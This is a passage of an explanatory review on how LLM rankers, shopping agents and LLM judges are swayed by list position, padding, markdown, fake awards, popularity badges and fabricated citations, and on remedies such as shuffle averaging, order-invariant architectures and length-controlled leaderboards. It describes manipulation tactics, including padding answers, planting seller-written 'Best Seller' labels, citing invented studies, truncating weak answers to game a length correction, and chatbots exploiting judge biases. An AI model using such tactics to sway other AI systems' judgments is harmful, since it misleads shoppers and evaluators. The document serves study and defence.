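The 37% figure also depends on a strong position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash chooses the top row about 58% of the time when the products are identical, but most models in the hotel audit were close to neutral. When Affonso replaced the shopper with one that judged only quality and price, the extra harm from joint learning fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7.

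### Asking the model to ignore position

The easiest remedy is an instruction to the model. Allouah and colleagues told their shopping agents not to be influenced by a product's position, and in another version added that the shopper was price-sensitive. The table gives the factor by which moving to the top row multiplied a product's odds of being chosen, calculated from their September 2025 estimates.

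| Model | Standard prompt | "Ignore position" | "Ignore position", price-sensitive shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

A factor of 1 would mean no effect. Stating what the shopper wanted helped the first two models more than telling them not to be biased by position, presumably because a clear priority leaves fewer close calls that position can decide. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, stating the preference overcorrected and gave the bottom row a small advantage.

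Zhang and colleagues tried five wordings on their film ranker, including a persona and a list of rules, and promo@5 stayed between 0.120 and 0.130. This is a weak test of instructions in general, because the ranker computes its scores from the probabilities of the words in each description and writes no answer. An instruction to reason step by step therefore could not produce any written reasoning.

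### Changing how the ranker works

The other remedies change the model itself or the way the system runs it. Zhang and colleagues compared several of them on the same films. They measured ranking quality by nDCG@10, which rewards placing the most relevant items near the top of the first ten and equals 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Remedy | nDCG@10 | Promo@5 | Cost of each ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
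| None | 0.829 | 0.120 | 1× |
| Averaging over 20 shuffles | 0.848 | about 0 | 20× |
| Training on shuffled lists | 0.849 | 0.117 | 1× |
| Consistency regularisation | 0.777 | 0.007 | 1× |
| Order-invariant architecture | 0.784 | 0.000 | 1× |
| Pointwise scoring | 0.763 | 0.000 | one call per item |

**Averaging** means scoring the list in many shuffled orders and taking each item's mean score. The order the client submits then hardly affects the ranking, and quality improves because some errors cancel out. The near-zero promo@5 is an inference, since the researchers did not rerun the attack against the averaged ranker. Averaging needs no access to the model's internals, so it also works with commercial models, but scoring the list many times multiplies the cost.

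A service could instead sort every submitted list into one fixed order, for instance by product number. This would take almost no extra work, and resubmitting the same lamps would then achieve nothing. But Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, point out that the ranking would still depend on position. Some lamp would benefit from its product number, and a client could still change the positions by adding or removing other candidates.

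**Training on shuffled lists** barely weakened the attack, probably because Zhang and colleagues had already inserted the relevant items at random positions, so their original training data contained no link between position and relevance for shuffling to remove. Qiao and colleagues had more success when they started from search results in which early passages really were more relevant. They rotated the passages through different positions and gave more weight in training to under-represented movements between input and output ranks. Over ten datasets, shuffling the input lowered the average nDCG@10 of an existing reranker, FIRST, from 0.516 to 0.498, and that of their version, DebiasFirst, from 0.524 to 0.520.

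DebiasFirst did worse than FIRST when the relevant passage was already among the first four. A ranker that ignores order loses the useful information in a search engine's ordering, so this remedy suits shuffled or chronological lists better than results from a good search engine.

**Consistency regularisation** trains the model on the same list in two orders at once and adds a penalty when its scores differ. The loss that Zhang and colleagues minimise is

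L = L(rank) + λ × KL(p₁ ‖ p₂)

where L(rank) penalises ranking mistakes, p₁ and p₂ are the model's scores for the two orders expressed as probabilities, KL measures how far those probabilities diverge, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For books, this cut promo@5 from 0.480 to 0.067 and nDCG@10 from 0.618 to 0.552.

Frohmann and colleagues found no such loss of quality. They trained Qwen3-4B to score text passages, using a similar penalty on differences between orders, and it reached an nDCG@10 of 0.459, compared with 0.449 for ordinary training. They chose the strength of the penalty on held-out data, while Zhang and colleagues report a single setting, λ = 1. This may explain some of the difference in results. The two studies also used different tasks and training labels.

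Their study also shows why ranking quality is not enough to judge a remedy. Many systems keep every passage whose score exceeds a threshold. Frohmann and colleagues reshuffled the candidates and measured the overlap between the sets kept each time, which is the number of passages in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap was 66% after ordinary training and 84% with the consistency penalty, though the two models had almost the same nDCG@10. Averaging the untrained model over ten shuffles gave 71%, as did a single pass through GPT-5.4, a much stronger model.

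Calibration is meant to correct position bias with less computation. *Learning from Emptiness* (2026) runs a reranker on empty passages to see which positions it favours, then corrects the real scores for that preference. The paper reports that this lets a model with 0.6 billion parameters rival larger ones. When Frohmann and colleagues applied the method to their own scorer, nDCG@10 went from 0.370 to 0.372 and the overlap between kept sets did not improve.

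**An order-invariant architecture** prevents the order of candidates from affecting their ranking. *One Pass, Any Order* introduces InvariRank, which blocks attention between candidates so that the model processes each one with only the user's history and the instructions. It also gives every candidate the same position numbers, starting just after that shared text. Both changes are necessary. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, promo@5 was still 0.070 with only the attention block and 0.090 with only the shared numbering.

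Ranking quality fell less for films, where nDCG@10 dropped from 0.829 to 0.784, than for books, where it dropped from 0.618 to 0.510. InvariRank's designers attribute this kind of loss to the missing comparisons between candidates. InvariRank's score for a lamp depends only on the shopper and that lamp, so it is in effect a pointwise ranker that processes the whole list in one pass.

Pointwise scoring had the lowest quality in the film test, but Frohmann and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage when it was used to judge whether single passages were relevant, where comparison adds little. Comparing passages matters more when the evidence is spread across several documents. In that setting, scoring ten passages together raised nDCG@10 by 0.043. Neither pointwise scoring nor InvariRank stops the model from misjudging a film's content, and with both, 15.7% of the attacker's films still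 reached the top five for that reason.

Some designs try to reduce the influence of order while still letting the model compare candidates. Du and Liu (2026), in *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models*, rank job candidates. Pointwise scoring would process the same job posting again with every résumé. Their system instead reads the résumés together and restructures attention and position numbering to reduce the influence of order. Zhang and colleagues also tested a T5 model that reads the list in both directions. It had the best film rankings, at 0.876, and a promo@5 of 0.057, but it also differed from the other rankers in size and training, so reading in both directions may not be the cause.

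None of these rankers helps an agent that never looks past the first page of a shop. Li and colleagues addressed this problem by having the agent establish the shopper's requirements before browsing and check its decision before buying. In the 2,112-product shop, this raised GPT-5.6-Sol's rate of best purchases from 0% to 80%. The much smaller Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4.2% with the same procedure on an easier set of tasks. More reasoning also helped in the smaller shop, where, with every steering tactic active, GPT-5.6-Sol went from 51.7% on its low setting to 90% on its high one. Whoever runs the agent can use both remedies without the cooperation of a platform that profits from the order.

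## Length, detail and formatting

A lamp seller can pad a description, add information to it or change its layout, and a model could respond to any of these changes. The table shows four descriptions of the same lamp.

| Version | Description | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | LED desk lamp with an adjustable arm and three brightness levels. | 11 |
| Padded | This LED desk lamp is a lamp for your desk that gives LED light. Its adjustable arm can be adjusted, and its three brightness levels let you choose between three levels of brightness. | 33 |
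| More informative | LED desk lamp with an adjustable arm and three brightness levels. The arm reaches 45 cm and the lamp draws 9 watts. It runs from a USB-C cable and has a two-year guarantee. | 33 |
| Structured | **LED desk lamp** • Adjustable arm • Three brightness levels | 8 |

The padded version repeats the original facts, and the structured version only changes their layout, so if a model chooses either one more often than the original, the increase is a presentation effect. The informative version adds facts that a buyer might care about. It has the same number of words as the padded version, so a measurement or correction based only on length treats the two alike.

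### Padding versus completeness

Several research groups reported in 2023 that model judges favoured longer answers, whether comparing two answers or scoring one at a time. The developers of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model judge compares chatbots' answers, knew about this preference but did not correct for it, because people had shown a similar one. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) write in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that leaving it uncorrected became a problem once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, because chatbots could exploit the judge's biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

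A preference for longer answers can be reasonable, since longer answers often contain more information. Soumik tested five judges from April to June 2025 and published the comparison in April 2026. It uses two sets of answer pairs to separate padding from completeness. For the first, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. For the second, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers from an average of 485 words to 182, so the longer versions were more complete. A judge that favours length alone would pick the longer answer in both sets, while one that responds to content would favour it only in the second.

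The padding score for the first set is

score = share of pairs where the judge picks the longer answer − share where it picks the shorter

A score of +1 means the judge always picks the longer answer, and −1 means it always picks the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, so it picked the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one across the 50 pairs. If it declared no ties, it picked the longer answer 36 times and the shorter one 14 times. A score of zero can mean the judge always declared a tie, which was the expected verdict, or that it picked longer and shorter answers equally often.

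| Judge | Padding score, basic prompt | Padding score, step-by-step reasoning | Padding score, reasoning plus rubric, both orders | Preferred the complete answer, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

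All five judges nearly always preferred the complete answer to the truncated one. With the basic prompt, the Llama and Gemini models also favoured padding, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter answer. Claude's lean amounts to only six pairs out of 50, which could be chance. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored those pairs by actual length, so the score is a better measure of preference for longer text than of preference for padding.

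The effect of padding depended on the prompt as well as the model. Asking for step-by-step reasoning moved GPT-4o from near neutral to +0.26 and removed Claude's lean towards brevity. The rubric in the last set of padding scores includes completeness and depth of reasoning, which might reward text that merely looks thorough, but the reasoning instruction had already produced most of the change. Someone who knew only that GPT-4o would judge a submission therefore couldn't tell whether padding would help.

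Soumik's padded answers were meant to be as good as the short ones, but padding can also help a worse answer win. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, used a larger model to lengthen the worse answer in each pair of a judging benchmark, roughly doubling its length. They tested two small open models as judges. Llama 3.1 8B then chose the worse answer 58.5% of the time, up from 24.9%, and Mistral 7B did so 65.7% of the time, up from 34.7%. When the researchers cut the lengthened answers back to about their original length, the error rates fell to 24.6% for Llama and 29.9% for Mistral. The extra text evidently caused the increase in errors, although cutting an answer short also removes its ending, which may count against it.

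*BIASSCOPE* is an automated search for many kinds of judging bias, such as a preference for novel information. Rewrites based on these biases raised the two judges' error rates by 21.5 and 20 percentage points. Truncating the rewrites reduced these increases to 3 and 1.4 points. Lai and colleagues conclude from the remaining increases that longer text is not the main cause, but most of the increase disappeared along with the added text. Truncation may also have removed the passages that carried the other biases, so the test cannot show how much of the increase came from length.

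### Formatting

Chatbots usually format their answers with markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and lists. In another of Soumik's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 answers in two versions with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose, and the judges saw each pair in both orders. The judges' preferences, on the same scale as before with positive scores favouring markdown, were +0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro), +0.72 (Gemini 2.5 Flash), +0.68 (Claude Sonnet 4), +0.40 (Llama 3.3 70B) and +0.10 (GPT-4o).

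The preference depended on the subject. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the markdown version every time. On creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o favoured prose, with a score of −0.45. Some of this may be reasonable, since headings and lists can make a technical answer easier to follow. Soumik and a volunteer read 30 of the pairs without knowing which side would be formatted. They preferred markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the judges and 53% for GPT-4o. The two readers agreed on only about half the pairs, so their choices cannot establish what people in general prefer. Still, the gap is large for the Gemini models, which chose markdown at least 90% of the time.

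A judge that doesn't favor padded answers can still favor formatted ones, as Claude Sonnet 4 did. Changing the prompt can also reduce one bias while increasing the other. Prompting Claude to reason step by step lowered its markdown score from +0.68 to +0.49 but raised its padding score from −0.12 to +0.06.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

One way to deal with verbosity bias is to correct the judge's results afterwards, without changing the judge. AlpacaEval gives a chatbot 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. Dubois and colleagues estimate what that win rate would be if the two answers were equally long.

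They start by fitting a regression to the judge's verdicts:

Pr(win) = logistic[ (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ ]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The first term is the difference in general strength between the chatbot m and the baseline b. In the second term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the weight that length receives. The function tanh flattens out for large values, so the thousandth extra word counts for much less than the tenth. The third term adjusts for γₓ, the difficulty of instruction x.

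The regression estimates φ separately for each chatbot, based on how the chatbot's chance of winning varies with the length of its answer relative to the baseline's. Setting d to zero then removes the length term, and the length-controlled win rate is the average of the resulting win probabilities across instructions.

Suppose a chatbot's strength term is 0.2, its length weight is 0.8, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, on instructions of average difficulty. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the length term adds 0.61, for a total of 0.81 and a win rate of 69%. Without the length term, the win rate is 55%.

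The researchers tested the correction by telling the same models either to be as brief as possible while including everything necessary, or to "answer with as much detail as possible". The table gives the models' win rates against the baseline's ordinary answers.

| Model | Win rate | Told to be brief | No length instruction | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
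| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

One sentence in the prompt could change GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by more than 40 points. Correcting for length reduced that range to about ten points. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, because brief answers can leave out useful information. For Claude 2.1, the instruction to be detailed still added five points after the correction, which put it level with a version of GPT-4 that scored 30.2% without any length instruction.

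On the leaderboard, the correction mostly helped proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers. Claude 3 Opus, for example, wrote about a third less than the baseline and rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. The largest falls were among open models trained on human preferences. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with such models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

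The corrected ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models in common the improvement could be chance (p = 0.07). If the improvement is real, it suggests that the judge gave length more weight than people did. Closer agreement with people's votes doesn't rule out length bias in the corrected ranking, because those votes also favour longer answers.

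Correcting for length created a new way to cheat. The researchers took GPT-4's answers, kept those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut all the others to a few characters. The raw win rate was only 3.7%, but almost every loss involved a very short answer, so the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% for answers of equal length. The published version therefore adds a penalty on large length weights, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before it attributes them to length. This cut the manipulated answers' score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

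As published in 2024, AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline, so its scores are of little use for comparing current chatbots. The method can be applied to any judge and to other features, such as the number of lists.

### Style control for human votes

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, applies a similar correction to human votes. Its users see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. The site calculates ratings with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and sets the probability that A beats B to logistic(β_A − β_B). In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the organisation then behind the site, introduced "style control", which adds four features of the answers:

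Pr(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The features are an answer's length and its counts of headings, bold passages and lists. Each z is the difference between the two answers' values for a feature, divided by the sum of those values and then normalised. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for more between short answers. Before normalisation, it gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens but 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. Each γ is the weight that voters appear to give a feature, and the corrected ranking uses the model strengths that remain after accounting for these weights.

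LMSYS's regression gave length a weight of 0.249 and the three markdown features weights between 0.019 and 0.031. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit advantage in normalised length would raise a model's chance of winning a vote from 50% to 56%, while a one-unit advantage in headings would raise it only to 50.6%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Much of the apparent appeal of lists therefore seems to come from their appearing in longer answers.

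The correction lowered GPT-4o mini from joint 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from joint 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Although formatting had a small weight on average, it could matter a lot for a particular model. Correcting only for length moved Claude 3 Opus up to 14th, while correcting only for markdown moved it up to 8th.

Unlike AlpacaEval, style control estimates one length weight for all models together, so a developer who truncated one model's weak answers would have little influence on that model's length correction.

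Arena still uses style control, which its *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), updated in July, describes as a correction for the influence of presentation on voters. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company made an exception for its leaderboard of search-enabled models in August 2025, making uncorrected ratings the default because style had different effects on search answers. In May 2026, it used the same technique to correct for two other biases in votes collected during ordinary chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models gained an advantage if their own developer had supplied the earlier replies in the conversation.

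Arena has also added emoji and emotional tone to its set of style features. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that controls for length, markdown and the time an answer takes to load.

### How a correction can penalise useful detail

Both methods infer the effect of length from answers that also differ in other ways. Suppose a chatbot matches the baseline's length on half of its questions and wins 50% of those. On the other half, it adds a worked explanation that makes the answer longer and better, and it wins 70%. Its raw win rate is 60%. A regression like AlpacaEval's, but without the penalty on large weights, would link the extra wins to length. Setting the length difference to zero would then give a win rate of 50%, which leaves out the improvement from the explanations.

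A second chatbot that padded the same half of its answers and fooled the judge 70% of the time would produce identical data, so no regression on length and verdicts can distinguish the two. LMSYS acknowledged the problem, noting that step-by-step explanations of reasoning questions, for example, may increase both length and quality. It said it hoped to run randomised trials. Dubois and colleagues note that their method assumes the user wants to compare the answers as if they were equally long. This makes sense when both answers are equally complete, but not when one lamp description includes the power source and the other omits it.

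Another approach is to check the content directly. For an optional ranking, Arena now extracts individual claims from each answer, checks them against credible online sources and gives the resulting factuality score a weight of 25%. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between factuality and people's preferences, so the score adds information that votes and style features mostly don't capture. It could also discourage detail, because each additional claim could be wrong. Arena doesn't set the weight to 100%, partly because an answer with no claims would be fully factual but useless.

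### What a submitter gains from padding

The benefit of padding depends on the judge, its prompt and any later correction for length. On the 2025 evidence, padding would help with Llama 3.3 70B or the two Gemini 2.5 models, and might hurt slightly with Claude Sonnet 4 under a basic prompt. It could help a lot with a small open judge, even if the padded answer is worse than its competitor. A leaderboard's length correction would remove most of the gain. These experiments used answers to questions, so a shopping agent reading product descriptions may respond differently.

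A submitter usually doesn't know which model will judge the submission or what prompt that model will receive, so padding is risky. Adding relevant facts is safer, since every judge in Soumik's comparison strongly preferred complete answers to truncated ones.

Whoever runs the judge can measure its preference directly by taking about 50 typical submissions, making a padded copy of each and a version with an important part missing, and running every pair in both orders under the real prompt. Fifty pairs are enough to detect a bias as large as Llama's but not one as small as Claude's. The operator would need to repeat the test after any change to the model or the prompt, because step-by-step reasoning alone made GPT-4o, which had been nearly neutral, favour padding.

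## Claims of authority and popularity

If a seller adds a lamp's wattage to its description, the model can compare it with the shopper's request. Claims such as "Winner of a 2026 design award" and "Over 100,000 sold" instead report what other people thought of the lamp. The first is an authority cue, a mark of expertise or endorsement such as an award, a citation or the name of an institution. The second is a popularity cue. A model that has only the listing cannot check the award or the sales figure, but ignoring them would sometimes be a mistake.

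### When a credential is evidence

A cue is evidence of quality if good items carry it more often than poor ones. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures how strongly a finding moves a model with the "weight of evidence", the change in the log-odds that the model gives to a hypothesis:

w = logit(p after) − logit(p before), where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

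For an ideal reasoner, Bayes' rule sets this weight to ln[Pr(claim | good lamp) / Pr(claim | poor lamp)]. Suppose half of all lamps are good, and 60% of good lamps and 10% of poor lamps have won the award. If every claim is honest, the ratio is 6, and reading the claim should raise the probability that a lamp is good from 50% to 86%. The table shows what happens as sellers who never won the award start to claim it.

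| Sellers without the award who claim it anyway | Good lamps with the claim | Poor lamps with the claim | Weight of evidence | Chance that a lamp with the claim is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 10% | 1.79 | 86% |
| 10% | 64% | 19% | 1.21 | 77% |
| 50% | 80% | 55% | 0.37 | 59% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |

A model can reasonably give weight to a seller's claim of an award when false claims are rare, either because lying would hurt the seller or because someone else controls who can display the award. It is a mistake to give a claim that anyone can type as much weight as a verified one. A model can avoid this mistake without checking each award if it has a realistic estimate of how often such claims are false. If sellers of poor products lie much more readily than sellers of good ones, the claim should even count against the product.

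Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, suggest that models may trust citations because they were trained on text in which people use them as a shortcut. That trust can be useful. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), models settled conflicting reports better when they also received information about the outlets' credibility.

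Models also give a source more or less weight depending on the subject. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, attached different source names to content with the same meaning and had twelve models choose between the versions. When choosing seminar readings, the models picked the version labeled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health papers and 19% of the time for computer vision papers. They picked the version labeled Best Buy, an electronics retailer, 97% of the time for electronics but 51% of the time for groceries.

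Other responses in the same experiments are harder to defend. When Khan and colleagues replaced the names with credentials, the models consistently favoured journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite them. Some models preferred sources with more followers, while others preferred those with fewer. The models' preferences among news outlets also changed depending on whether they were given an outlet's age or the year it was founded, although the two carry the same information.

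The models generally recognised a source under other names, such as its web address, if the spelling was similar. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but 53% under its handle on X. The researchers warn that impostors could exploit this reliance on spelling by using names that look similar to the real ones.

### Weaker candidates with better credentials

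In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a benchmark called BiasRecBench, which gives a model a small set of options, typically five, of which one is best by a fixed standard. They then add a cue, such as a credential, to one of the weaker options and see whether the model changes its choice.

A wide quality gap would hide the cue's effect, and with no gap there would be no wrong choice. BiasRecBench therefore uses narrow gaps in three tasks, with 200 cases each:

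- **Reviewing papers.** The best option is an accepted paper with reviewers' scores above 7, and the alternatives are borderline rejections with scores between 5 and 6.
- **Shopping.** The best product has every attribute in the search query, and the alternatives each lack one secondary attribute, such as the preferred brand.
- **Hiring.** The best applicant meets all three criteria of education, experience and skills, and the others meet exactly two.

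The main measure is accuracy, the share of cases in which the model picks the best option, before and after the cue is added. The other two measures are how often the model picks the promoted option and how often its choice stays the same. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the authority and popularity cues.

| Model | Papers, authority | Papers, popularity | Shopping, authority | Shopping, popularity | Hiring, authority |
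|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5 → 60.0 | 92.5 → 67.0 | 86.5 → 76.5 | 86.5 → 62.5 | 64.5 → 44.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.0 → 57.0 | 90.0 → 78.0 | 93.5 → 84.5 | 84.0 → 55.5 | 83.5 → 41.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0 → 84.0 | 94.0 → 86.0 | 86.0 → 77.5 | 86.0 → 66.5 | 82.0 → 73.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.0 → 68.0 | 85.0 → 69.0 | 89.5 → 84.0 | 89.5 → 71.0 | 80.0 → 74.5 |

Accuracy fell in every case tested. Claims about sales and popularity cut shopping accuracy by 18.5 to 28.5 points. (The paper reports a loss of 24.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro, but its before and after figures differ by 28.5.) Authority cues on papers and job applications reduced accuracy most for the two Gemini models, with Gemini 3 Pro losing about 40 points.

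The authority cues for papers include prestigious affiliations such as Google DeepMind, as well as claims that the paper is a finalist for a best-paper award or that a Turing Award winner supervised the work. Another is a claim that three senior area chairs, who help decide which papers a conference accepts, recommend acceptance. That would be strong evidence if true, since the benchmark defines a good paper by its reviewers' verdict, so the models' error was to believe the claim. Because the cues are not limited to affiliations, the results do not show how much an affiliation alone would influence the models.

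Plain boasting was far less effective. Rewriting a weaker paper to announce an unprecedented paradigm shift changed accuracy by between −3 and +4 points. In hiring, notes saying that the applicant had a competing offer or could start at once did not lower any of the four models' accuracy. In the shopping task, flash-sale notices lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 18 points and that of the other three models by at most 2.5. Either kind of claim takes only a sentence to add, but the models tended to discount a candidate's praise of itself more than a statement that other people had praised or bought it.

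Accuracy without any cue was unstable, ranging from 56.5% to 91% between tests for Gemini 3 Pro in the hiring task, so small differences in these results mean little. Losses of 30 or 40 points are much harder to attribute to noise.

### Reasoning models

Three of the four models in the table reason at length before they answer. The exception, GPT-4o, lost the least on papers with either cue. Tang and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-14B with a DeepSeek model of the same size that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output.

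| Test | Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, authority | 78.0 → 51.0 | 77.0 → 56.0 |
| Shopping, popularity | 82.5 → 66.5 | 87.5 → 66.5 |
| Hiring, authority | 71.3 → 68.0 | 81.3 → 68.7 |

In shopping and hiring, the reasoning model started with an advantage of five to ten points, but the cue removed nearly all of it.

In one case, a shopper searched for a deep stainless steel frying pan, and DeepSeek-R1 chose one with three bonded layers of metal, citing its even heating and higher oven-safe temperature. When the researchers added "Amazon's Choice" and "Best Seller" to another pan's listing, the model switched to that pan and cited the labels as part of its justification. In the hotel audit, by contrast, the models' stated reasons hardly ever mentioned list position. Someone who reads an agent's explanation may therefore notice the influence of a popularity claim,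 though one case is not enough to tell how often this happens.

### Why a wider quality gap hides the effect

Tang and colleagues repeated the hiring task with GPT-4o and a wider gap between applicants, with the weaker ones meeting only one of the three criteria. When the gap was one criterion, an endorsement from an authority had cut accuracy from 85% to 73.5%. When the gap was two, accuracy was 98.5% without the endorsement and 99% with it. An invented background at a famous university or company lowered accuracy by seven points with the narrow gap but did not lower it with the wide one.

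GPT-4o may still have given weight to the endorsement when the gap was wide. With the narrow gap, the endorsement raised the applicant's share of choices from 13% to 26.5%, which multiplies the odds by 2.4 and corresponds to a weight of 0.88. If the endorsement had the same weight with the wide gap, an applicant who would otherwise win 0.5% of the time would win 1.2% of the time. That is one or two extra wins in 200 cases, too few for the experiment to detect.

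Like a favourable position, a fake credential therefore helps most when products are closely matched. A fake award would do almost nothing for a lamp that clearly fails the shopper's requirements, but it could roughly double the sales of one nearly as good as the leading lamp.

### Badges that the platform controls

Allouah and colleagues attached badges to products at random in their mock shop, so a badge carried no information about the product. The table shows how each change would affect a product that the model otherwise chooses 10% of the time. The row for reviews is based on the same estimated weights.

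| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

The "Overall Pick" badge at least doubled a product's share with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and nearly doubled it with GPT-4.1. A seller with the badge could raise the price by 92%, 65% and 138% respectively without losing share. Tags saying that only a few items remained had no clear effect with Claude or GPT-4.1 and slightly reduced sales with Gemini. The models still preferred products with the badge when they received the list as plain data. Telling the models to prioritise price reduced the badge's premium, which suggests that models rely more on endorsements when shoppers give them few other criteria.

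The badge was uninformative in the experiment, but the models had no way to detect that. On a real marketplace, such a badge might reflect sales and returns that the listing leaves out, and a seller normally can't award it to itself. An agent that gives it considerable weight may choose well, provided the platform awards it honestly. Marking down a listing tagged "Sponsored" can be reasonable for a similar reason, since the tag indicates that money influenced the placement.

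A label such as "#1 Best Seller" deserves less trust when the seller writes it than when the platform awards it. BiasRecBench's popularity claims included "Amazon's Choice" and "#1 Best Seller", which the researchers inserted into product titles or descriptions. A model that reads the page as one block of text may not distinguish these imitations from the platform's own badges. Review counts and ratings raise the same problem when merchants supply the data, particularly for GPT-4.1, where a rating only 0.1 higher had as much effect as the "Overall Pick" label.

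### Fabricated citations in judged answers

A model probably knows nothing about a product with an invented award, but its training may allow it to recognise a false claim that comes with a fabricated citation. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested whether models would recognise such claims. They took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. A language model rewrote the incorrect answers to add fake studies and scholarly jargon. For instance, it cited a fake 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." for the claim that phones die if charged past 100%.

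Judges then had to pick the correct answer from each pair. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 78.8% of the time, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b 71.2%, and Gemma 4 26B 51%, which is about chance.

The citations may not have caused all the errors. The rewriting also made the correct answers sound casual or unsure, and the researchers don't report the judges' accuracy on the original pairs. For a rough comparison, a companion test on the same benchmark used confident wording for the incorrect answers and hesitant wording for the correct ones, without citations. The three judges still scored between 92% and 99%, so an unsure tone is unlikely to explain most of the errors in the citation test.

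Some of the questions are debatable. One asks what link Andrew Wakefield's paper in *The Lancet* confirmed. The answer labelled correct says, hesitantly, that vaccines and autism are not linked, while the one labelled incorrect says that the paper documented a link. The paper was real, though fraudulent and later retracted, so the second answer describes its contents but misleads the reader about whether vaccines and autism are linked.

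Khurana and colleagues found more mixed results when they tested single claims instead of pairs. Their AuthorityBench presents true and false claims with real citations, with fabricated citations and without any. The claims cover general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Another model, Qwen3-8B, labelled the seven tested models' responses as accurate or not.

When a claim was false, fabricated citations reduced errors by 6.5 to 13.9 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They increased errors by up to 4.6 points for two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, and made no clear difference for DeepSeek V3.2. When a claim was true, they increased errors for all seven models, by 3 to 22 points.

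Claude, GPT and Llama seem to become more likely to reject claims with citations, not to accept them. That would reduce their mistakes on false claims and increase their mistakes on true ones. If so, faking a source for a false claim would backfire, but an honest writer who cited a source could also lose credibility. Real citations raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models. The Gemma results better fit the usual account of authority bias, and a Gemma model was also the weakest judge in the experiment by Yin and colleagues.

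The two experiments use different tasks as well as different models. In one, a judge compares two answers, only one of which has a citation, and the citation may make that answer look better supported than the other. In the second, a model assesses a single claim with no alternative beside it, and may treat the citation as another thing that could be wrong.

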